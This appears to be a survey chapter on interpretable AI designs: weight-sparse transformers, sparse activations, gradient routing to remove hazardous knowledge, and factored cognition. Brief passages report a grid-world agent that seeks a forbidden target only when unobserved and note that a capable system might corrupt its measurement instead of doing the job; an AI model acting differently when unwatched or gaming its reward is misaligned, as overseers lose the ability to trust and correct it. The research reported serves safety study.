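At the same loss on a task, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since switching off their few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the training loss. Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits and lower loss by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Training can then select from more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones.

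So far this has worked only for small models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the same limit. Training for longer lowered the training loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### Why sparse models cost so much

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. If training a dense model cost $10,000, a sparse model that matched it would cost between $1 million and $10 million. An appendix by Gao and colleagues explains the main reasons:

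- **Chips are built for dense blocks of numbers.** Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. When zeros are scattered irregularly, the chip must either multiply by all of them in its fast units or skip them in its slow ones. Skipping was faster only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero.
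- **Training still involves the zeros.** To decide which weights to keep, the program calculates an update for every weight, including those that will go straight back to zero.
- **The training program keeps dense records.** It stores running averages of past updates for every weight. Dropping most of these records saved memory but made the models noticeably worse.
- **The network starts dense.** Removing weights gradually gives better results, but much of the training then takes place before the model is fully sparse.

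Many neurons also stop responding to anything during training, which wastes the compute spent on them.

Gao and colleagues think further research could solve the training problems, but they regard the mismatch between sparse networks and chips as more fundamental. A chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to deliver each weight to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic. They conclude that nobody will be able to build frontier models this way. On LessWrong, the paper's first author (leogao, 2025) sets the more modest goal of a fully interpretable model roughly as capable as GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems work.

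### Bridges to ordinary models

If a frontier model has to be dense, a sparse model might still help explain it. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before each attention step and each layer of neurons, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts the sparse model's activations back into the dense model's.

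The training program rewards accurate conversion between the two models. It also runs mixed calculations that begin in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other. The result should match the dense model's own prediction. Eight bridges allow 2⁸, or 256, ways to mix the two models, so the program trains only on mixed calculations that cross once.

An auditor can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and send the change across the bridge to the dense model. Gao and colleagues first tested this on a channel for the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark and changed the channel as if the mark had been single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat "return True" as "while True", which needs a colon after it in Python. The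 probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

These results show that a few readable channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the two models do the rest of the calculation the same way. The dense model had only four layers, and a sparse partner for a whole frontier model would again be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest instead training a partner on one narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. An auditor would then have to choose the right examples in advance, and could miss a kind of deception that the examples didn't cover.

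### A replication and a problem with pruning

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories and got mostly similar results. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that involved choosing pronouns. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

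The researcher then tested whether the circuits showed what the full models were doing, and found four problems:

- **Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task.** The model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.
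- **Some circuits left out an important step.** In one full model, an attention head looked back at the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token and worked only because the remaining values were close to zero everywhere except at the name.
- **Nodes changed their meaning.** One node responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the pruned one.
- **Circuits failed where the full model succeeded.** The researcher pruned a model on sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the two people were always of opposite sexes. A circuit can get these right by matching the pronoun to Leo, or by choosing the opposite of Mia's sex. The second method fails if both people are men. The full model was right on 81 percent of same-sex sentences, but many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero.

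These failures are possible because pruning optimizes only for low loss and few nodes. It also removes so much of the network at once that the remaining nodes can work together in new ways. For example, transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. If 50 nodes each contribute a little to the right answer and pruning keeps only two, the rescaling can amplify those two until they seem sufficient. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

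The replication therefore casts doubt on the pruning method, but it doesn't show whether sparse training makes a model's real computation simpler. To find out, someone would have to compare sparse and dense models again, using a method that reliably finds faithful circuits, and check whether the sparse models' advantage remains.

The criticism may also apply less strongly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication zeroed the nodes it removed, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but found that even the simple pronoun task then took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing.

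Circuits are also hard to compare between models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in simple Lean proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits of a dense model and a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero overlapped little, sometimes barely more than by chance. When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the program broke the ties at random.

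Even so, the circuits contained some real information. Sheng and Fu switched off the parts of a sparse model that appeared only in its circuits for proofs combining several rules. The model got worse at those proofs but remained about as good at single-rule proofs.

### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse training is to study individual weights on all kinds of text, leaving the rest of the model intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

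To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.004. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0005, the rule accounts for 0.0035 of the 0.004 increase, or 87.5 percent. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0036, those places account for 10 percent.

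A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75 percent and the second is at most 25 percent. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would be useless. The strictest version of the test requires good results across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passes on new text | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
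| Sparse model from the replication, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of explainable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. This evidence for sparse training doesn't rely on pruning, and removing one weight is much less likely than pruning to make the rest of the network behave in unfamiliar ways.

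But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of a sparse model's weights are zero and therefore need no explanation, but this does little to help a reviewer who wants to understand the nonzero ones.

Some of the failures may come from the method. The rules are short Python programs based on nearby tokens, so they can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

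A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, and each of its nine input weights has its own rule, some for numbers with one, two or three digits. A reviewer would still have to work out how the nine combine and what the rest of the network does with the result.

### Making activations sparse

Designers can leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. An early attempt from Anthropic, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), replaced the function that each neuron applies to its sum. The new function multiplies each neuron's sum by its share of the layer's total, calculated so that large sums get a much larger share. Four neurons with sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1 then have activations of about 2, 0, 2 and 0. The function hardly changes sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, so a concept that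 relies on one neuron keeps its strength. If the concept is spread evenly over four neurons, with sums of 1, 1, 1 and 1, each shrinks to a quarter.

On its own, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a step that rescales the layer's activations. With this step, the model performed like an ordinary one between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger, and training was less than 1 percent slower.

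People who spent a minute or two on each neuron found a plausible meaning for about 60 percent of the neurons in models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. At 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

The rescaling that restored performance probably also restored some of the superposition. It amplifies concepts that the new function had shrunk, so they can still affect the output even though someone inspecting the neurons would barely see them. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure of readability because it was based only on the text that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron that has one clear meaning when strongly active can have several others when weakly active.

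Strictly limiting how many neurons can be active at once can make each neuron easier to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

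The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Their model has to calculate every neuron's sum before it can pick the eight largest. They hope to limit the extra compute by borrowing from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

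### The ParityTransformer

The ParityTransformer is the largest test of strict activation sparsity so far. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. Before each layer of neurons, the model rewrites its activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the neurons receive only this sum, so they can't use anything the chosen directions leave out.

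Storing and searching a large dictionary at every layer would normally be too slow, so the ParityTransformer calculates each direction from its number in the dictionary instead. Each coordinate depends on certain digits of that number in binary. It is positive if those digits contain an even number of 1s and negative if they contain an odd number. Direction 5, for example, is 101 in binary. If the first coordinate uses the first and last digits, it is positive because they contain two 1s. If the second coordinate uses the first two digits, it is negative because they contain one.

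All the coordinates have the same size, and Mack and colleagues chose the rules so that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. To avoid checking the whole dictionary, the model scores a first group of directions and then checks only the directions linked to the highest-scoring ones.

The larger model needed 20 billion training tokens to reach roughly the loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, or 6.7 times as many. Each token also took about 1.2 times as long to process, so training took about 8 times as long. The smaller model needed 9.4 times as many tokens. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as long overall as for a dense model at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. Once the losses matched, the larger model did slightly better than the dense one on standard tests, though both were weak. On HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25 percent, the larger model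 scored 38.5 percent and the dense model 37.0 percent.

In return, an auditor gets features that the neurons actually use. On three standard tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to these features than to those of a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model. But the features were harder to describe, scoring 0.80 on an automated test of descriptions, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

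The ParityTransformer needs far less compute than OpenAI's sparse models, partly because it makes less of the network readable. The weights that process the features are still dense, and attention doesn't pass through the dictionary. Mack and colleagues tried adding the dictionary to attention too and reached a similar loss, but the features became harder to interpret.

### Sparse attention in an existing model

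Some sparsity can be added after a model has been trained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained models with up to 7 billion weights and added a gate to every link through which one token can draw information from another. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a chosen target.

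In OLMo-7B, only 0.44 percent of the links stayed open. The target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original model. By the rough conversion used earlier, that gap corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.3. Circuits for particular tasks had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

Draye and colleagues found these circuits by fixing the activations of everything outside them, so the circuits need the same faithfulness checks as OpenAI's. The method leaves the layers of neurons as dense as before. An auditor can more easily see which earlier words the model used, but still has to work out how the model processed them.

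## Training networks in separable modules

If a designer divides a network into modules, a reviewer can settle for knowing which module holds a given ability, even if nobody can read that module. This is a more modest goal than tracing the network's connections, which a reviewer of a sparse network hopes to do. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that controlling a few critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge, might support significant safety guarantees without a full understanding of the network.

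A company's model might contain knowledge of virology that a vaccine laboratory needs but most customers don't, and that a few might misuse. If one module held this knowledge, the company could test that module separately, replace it when better data arrived, or switch it off for everyone except the laboratory. Four such modules, each on or off, would give 16 (2⁴) versions of the model from a single training run.

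### Experts without a subject

A designer can decide before training what each module will contain, or let training divide up the work. Mixture-of-experts models, which are designed to save computation, leave the division to training. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because idle experts waste hardware. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of interpretable designs that developers typically optimise these models to balance the load, not to give each expert a clear meaning.

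Balancing the load can keep experts from specializing by subject. With eight experts, perfect balance gives each one 12.5 percent of the tokens. If medicine makes up 1 percent of the text, giving it its own expert would upset the balance, whereas a router that assigned tokens at random would balance the load perfectly. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) proposes grouping text that would change the weights in similar ways. This improved accuracy when researchers fine-tuned existing models to classify English text, but they haven't yet tried it in large-scale pretraining.

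Some evidence is more favourable to ordinary experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested twelve models and found that a probe reading one neuron inside an expert could often detect a concept almost perfectly, while probes reading single neurons in dense models did much worse. It concludes that mixture-of-experts models are inherently interpretable at the level of experts. But someone who plans to remove a model's knowledge of viruses by deleting an expert needs to know whether that expert holds all of it, and a neuron that responds to viruses doesn't show that.

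Researchers have also tried to train ordinary networks to divide into modules. Brain-inspired modular training, an early attempt on small networks, gave neurons positions in space and penalised long connections, so neurons that worked together ended up near each other. A later method was designed to reduce interaction between clusters of neurons. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method produced smaller circuits but didn't make the clusters more specialised by task.

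### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues assign the modules in advance, using labels on the training data:

1. The developer reserves some neurons for a subject, such as virology, and labels the training text that belongs to it.
2. The training program calculates the change to every weight as usual.
3. On virology text, the program cancels or reduces the changes outside the reserved part. Suppose an ordinary step would lower a shared weight by 0.04 and a reserved weight by 0.06. The program multiplies the first change by 0 and the second by 1, so only the reserved weight moves.
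4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons.
5. A little more training on ordinary text repairs the damage.

In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues reserved 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and labelled just 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "PCR". Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the model had to be repaired. After the repair and an attempt to restore the biology knowledge with two documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The biology figure hardly changed when they excluded the 20 labelled tokens, so the model had lost knowledge beyond those words.

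Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned something about viruses, they also help to predict unlabelled text about viruses. How much training changes the rest of the network depends on the remaining error. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, the error at that token's score is 0.99. If the reserved neurons have raised the probability to 90 percent, the error is 0.1, so training does much less to store the same knowledge in the other weights.

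This gives routing an advantage over data filtering, which removes a subject from the training text. A filter can't remove text that nobody has labelled, and the model learns from whatever remains. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories that mentioned forests or trees from a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. Routing removed more than filtering whenever some labels were missing, though it also made the model worse at other stories. With complete labels, filtering made relearning hardest.

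They also separated two habits of a simple agent. The agent moved around a grid and could reach a diamond or a ghost, but its supervisor could see which one it had reached in only some rounds. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the supervisor could see and to seek it otherwise. With routing, one expert learned from the observed diamond rounds and another from the observed ghost rounds, and the researchers used only the diamond expert. The resulting agent did about as well with 5 percent of rounds observed as other methods did with 30 percent. This works only if the remaining expert can behave sensibly alone, which may not hold for more complicated agents.

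### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. On labelled biology text, it cancels changes to all weights outside the reserved part, in every layer. On text that is clearly about something else, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. On text whose subject is uncertain, it trains the whole network normally.

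They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained models on filtered text. The first three columns below are each loss converted into compute. A figure of 38 percent means an ordinary model could predict that text equally well with 38 percent less training compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
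|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |

The figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on other text with the freed compute. For selective masking, the loss of general knowledge corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.05, far below the 100 or more for OpenAI's sparse models. The loss is this small because the modules remain as opaque as any other network.

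The masked model needed about two thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as the training set contained. Retraining on 13 million tokens undid a conventional unlearning method, which alters a finished model. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was weaker, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early, at about the same general ability. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the one trained without biology articles. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

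The small loss in capability applies to the model after deletion. Before deletion, the model was poor at biology, with a compute loss of 85 percent, so it would have been of little use to a vaccine laboratory. Looser masking reduced that loss to 30 percent, and deletion still raised it to 88 percent. A company that wants to sell both versions therefore has to accept less complete removal.

### One model with several removable subjects

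Roland and colleagues designed for both versions from the start and trained models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer's ordinary neurons are always on. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. On general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared weights adapt to its presence.

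The first test of the method used children's stories, with four topics as the removable subjects. In the table, a score of 1 means the model performs as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means it performs as well as that model did halfway through its training. The last column gives the scores after an attempt to restore each removed topic with a small sample of its stories.

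| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| One model with routed modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters trained on a finished model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Equal experts without a shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

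Even a model that had never seen a topic scored 0.78 on it, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. Deletion can't be expected to push the score below that without damaging the rest of the model.

The table also shows the risk of making modules too independent. With equal experts and no shared core, each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories. Adapters avoid this because developers train these small sets of extra weights separately, on top of a finished, frozen model. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, applies a similar idea to data ownership. Organisations train experts on their own data, then add them to a shared model or withdraw them later.

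In models with 800 million weights, trained on real scientific papers and code, adapters and routed modules both came close to the performance of five models trained on separately filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four subjects at once, the routed modules performed as well as they had alone, but the adapters interfered with one another.

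Routing was also better at removing subjects when some labels were missing. With half of the text unlabeled, the routed model scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its general score was 0.96, slightly below their 0.99.

Removal became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language from specialist text, while larger ones also learn the specialist content, so removal takes more from them. But they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-weight routed model did unexpectedly well on virology. They attribute that result to its training settings. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

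### Experts designed to be readable

A designer who wants to understand modules as well as remove them can make them much smaller. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many complete experts would take too much memory, so the model assembles each one from two halves, using 512 first halves and 512 second halves to form 512 × 512 combinations. Training penalizes low-confidence routing to experts.

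The table shows average scores on eight standard tests. The two models in each pair were trained on the same amount of text, and the scores for Monet come from the better of its two versions.

| Ordinary model and Monet | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million and 850 million weights | 46.3% and 45.3% | 49.2% and 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion and 1.4 billion weights | 48.4% and 47.8% | 51.8% and 51.0% |
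| 3.8 billion and 4.1 billion weights | 52.0% and 51.1% | 56.7% and 55.0% |

The benchmark gap is small, although Monet has slightly more weights at each size and the gap with five examples in the prompt is widest at the largest size. Auditing a model after training can lower performance more if the auditor insists on running the readable version. When Park and colleagues replaced part of the calculation in Google's Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's average benchmark score fell from 57.1 to 47.3 percent.

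The experts may be less clear than their labels suggest. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds", and it responds to SO₂ and CCl₄. But it also responds to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which in the passages shown are names for product recipes. "Capital letters followed by numbers" might be a more accurate label. Since nobody assigned this expert its subject, anyone who wants to remove chemistry has to find all the relevant experts after training, and may miss some.

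Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept larger experts but made fewer of their neurons active at a time. The router in their model, MoE-X, estimates how many of each expert's neurons will be active and favours experts with fewer. It makes this estimate from the average and spread of the expert's weights, without running the expert. If the weighted sums in an expert's neurons average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 percent of the neurons will be active. With an average of 0, half would be active, so the router favours the first expert.

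Yang and colleagues tested the idea behind this on chess, where anyone can check whether a neuron tracks the position on the board. Widening the layers of a small dense model raised the score for such neurons to 0.53. A narrower model read through a sparse autoencoder, with a similar total number of weights, scored 0.45. Yang and colleagues also report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is easier to interpret than sparse autoencoders, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much capability a modern model would lose.

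### How knowledge gets around a module

Mislabelled text is the easiest failure to measure. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, intending to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The part of the network meant to be kept learned as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. This leakage of less than 1 percent was lower in larger models, though the largest they tested was still tiny.

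Knowledge that belongs to several subjects is harder to confine to one module. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology that doctors also need. In the Wikipedia model, deleting the biology module lowered performance on medicine, chemistry and environment by 38 percent. Letting specialist text update the shared weights more often improves performance on kept subjects but leaves more knowledge of the removed ones after deletion. In the story models of Roland and colleagues, going from never allowing these updates to always allowing them raised the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04 and on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

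A user can also put the missing knowledge back by pasting, for example, a virology textbook into the prompt. Deleting knowledge from the model can't prevent this, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to it as filtering is.

### Supporting a claim of absence

Modularity mainly helps a designer support the claim that a model lacks a capability. The designer still has to specify what kind of attacker the claim covers. Roland and colleagues assumed one with full access to the weights and about half a million tokens of data per removed subject, and they expect an attacker with much more data or compute to recover some of the knowledge. The module also has to be deleted, because if a company only switches it off for certain customers, an intruder could still steal it from the company's servers. A developer who publishes a model's weights should delete the module first.

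Modules help much less with other claims. A reviewer who sees that the virology module was active while the model wrote an answer knows which knowledge the model may have drawn on. Cloud and colleagues suggest using such signals to control access. But the signal doesn't explain why the model gave that answer or limit what it will do on the next prompt.

The evidence that gradient routing can remove a capability from a language model consists only of losses on text. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and Roland and colleagues also measured only loss. A model with a higher loss on virology papers would probably be worse at laboratory planning, but nobody has deleted a module from a model that could do such planning and shown that it no longer can.

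## Splitting work into small steps that can be checked

Factored cognition divides a model's work into small, mostly independent subtasks, rather than dividing its network into modules. A reviewer then checks many short pieces of work instead of one long one, and the model doesn't need to be interpretable.

### A hundred assistants with fifteen minutes each

The research organisation Ought did much of the early work on this idea. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, you can look up facts and do calculations, but you can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose you can also hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. That gives you 25 extra hours of work. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, that adds another 2,500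 hours. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes, so each contribution is short enough for someone to check.

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's proposal for training capable AI systems that stay on the task people set them. A person answers questions by splitting them into smaller ones, with the help of many copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to imitate the team's answers. The person gets copies of the new model as assistants, the team can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that even a model far more capable than any person will have learned only from work in which a person could follow each step.

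This approach depends on whether difficult thinking can be split into small tasks without losing much. If it can't, a model trained this way will be less capable than ordinary ones, and developers will have a strong reason to train theirs differently.

### Rewarding each step or only the result

Most AI training rewards outcomes. A model trained this way on mathematics gets credit for a correct final answer, regardless of the steps it took. Process supervision checks or rewards the steps instead. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) compares process supervision to the way engineers assessed the James Webb Space Telescope. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

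Training on outcomes can also leave the parts of a system hard to interpret, even when each was designed for a clear purpose. MuZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess, has one network for representing the position and another for predicting how it will change. Training adjusts them together to win more games, so neither has to describe the game in a way a person could interpret.

Ought gives two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, for some important questions, such as what a policy will do over 30 years, the outcome arrives too late to learn from. Second, if a very capable system is rewarded whenever its results look good, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the job.

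OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that, on one set of mathematics problems, supervising the steps also led to significantly better performance than supervising outcomes, even when only the outcomes were judged. But supervising steps takes more human labour. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison on mathematical word problems, in which feedback on the steps made the reasoning more correct but required more labels.

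### One research question, from start to finish

Suppose a 30-year-old woman who is often tired asks an AI research assistant whether iron supplements would help her. Ought uses a similar question to illustrate a good process.

1. **Decomposition.** The model makes the question more precise: do iron tablets reduce tiredness in women of about her age who have low iron but no anaemia? It searches for studies and finds three. For each one, it needs to know whether the participants were like her, whether the researchers assigned the tablets at random, and whether the risk of bias was low.
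2. **Isolated answers.** The designer runs the model nine times, once for each question about each study. Each run sees one study and one question. It doesn't see the other answers, or anything to suggest that the woman is hoping for a yes.
3. **Recombination.** A last run discards every study with a "no" and summarises whatever remains.

| Study | Similar participants? | Random assignment? | Low risk of bias? | Result |
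|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| B | Yes | No | No | Discard |
| C | No, men over 60 | Yes | Yes | Discard |

A reviewer who doubts the final answer can check any of the nine entries against one paper, without repeating the rest of the work. But the answer could still be wrong even if all nine entries are right, because the table doesn't show whether the search missed a larger trial that found no benefit, or whether study A measured iron levels instead of tiredness.

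### What happened when people tried it

Before language models were good enough, Ought tested the idea on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), which examined whether judges could evaluate a claim about a film review they hadn't read. An expert read the review, wrote a claim that was very likely true or very likely false, and built an argument for it out of smaller claims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge was supposed to see only one step. Some decided whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, while others assumed the smaller claims were true and decided whether the main one followed. If the judges found any step too weak, the main claim counted as false.

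| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full argument, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the judges did, because Ought chose the rule for combining their ratings after seeing the data, and separately for each row. The best rule gave 55 percent even for judges who saw only the claim and so were guessing. Two other rules that Ought tried on the full arguments gave 59 and 55 percent.

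The comparison between the last two rows is more important, because it would show whether splitting an argument further helps. The difference is too small to tell, and some judges of the full arguments had more text to read. Ought's own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, knowing what the experiment was for. The evidence is therefore inconclusive, though it suggests that judges can catch some bad arguments without seeing them in full.

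Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world. The smaller claims established that the reviewer had noticed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the excitement was about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could object only with quotations, and so could not point out that evidence was missing.

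Ought also tried programming in relay, in the autumn of 2018. Each of 103 volunteers worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the puzzle. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In 48 total hours of work, the volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a faulty line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the fault. Some volunteers spent their whole turn reading. The relays went better when someone left a self-contained job for the next person, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

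That doesn't prove factored cognition fails. The players had little practice, 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, and nobody ran a matched comparison with people working alone. The players also worked in chains, where everyone inherits the whole problem, rather than in a tree, where each person gets a separate part.

### Early tests on language models

The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. On the simplest ones, the model was right 15 percent of the time when it answered directly and 66 percent when it wrote out each step. At three levels of nesting, the figures were 1.6 and 17 percent. On mathematical word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored about 22 percent when the examples it was given included worked steps, barely better than guessing. EleutherAI suspected that those steps still involved large leaps, such as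 recognising which formula applied.

Reppert and colleagues used decomposition in a working product, Ought's research assistant Elicit. The original program picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and used it to answer the question. When an answer was wrong, the developers looked through a record of every step, found the one that had failed, and split it into smaller steps or reworded it.

| Task | Original program | After repeated improvement |
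|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The record of steps made errors much easier to trace. The original program had misclassified 14 trials as having no placebo, and each error came from its choice of paragraph. But the improvement is weaker evidence for factored cognition than it looks. The developers had the program list the groups in each trial and ask whether any had received a placebo, as an expert would. Almost all the improvement on that task came from the cruder method of asking the same question about every paragraph. A simple keyword search scored 94 percent, though it could rarely describe the placebo. Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by letting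 the model make better use of long documents, which was much harder for models in 2022 than it is now.

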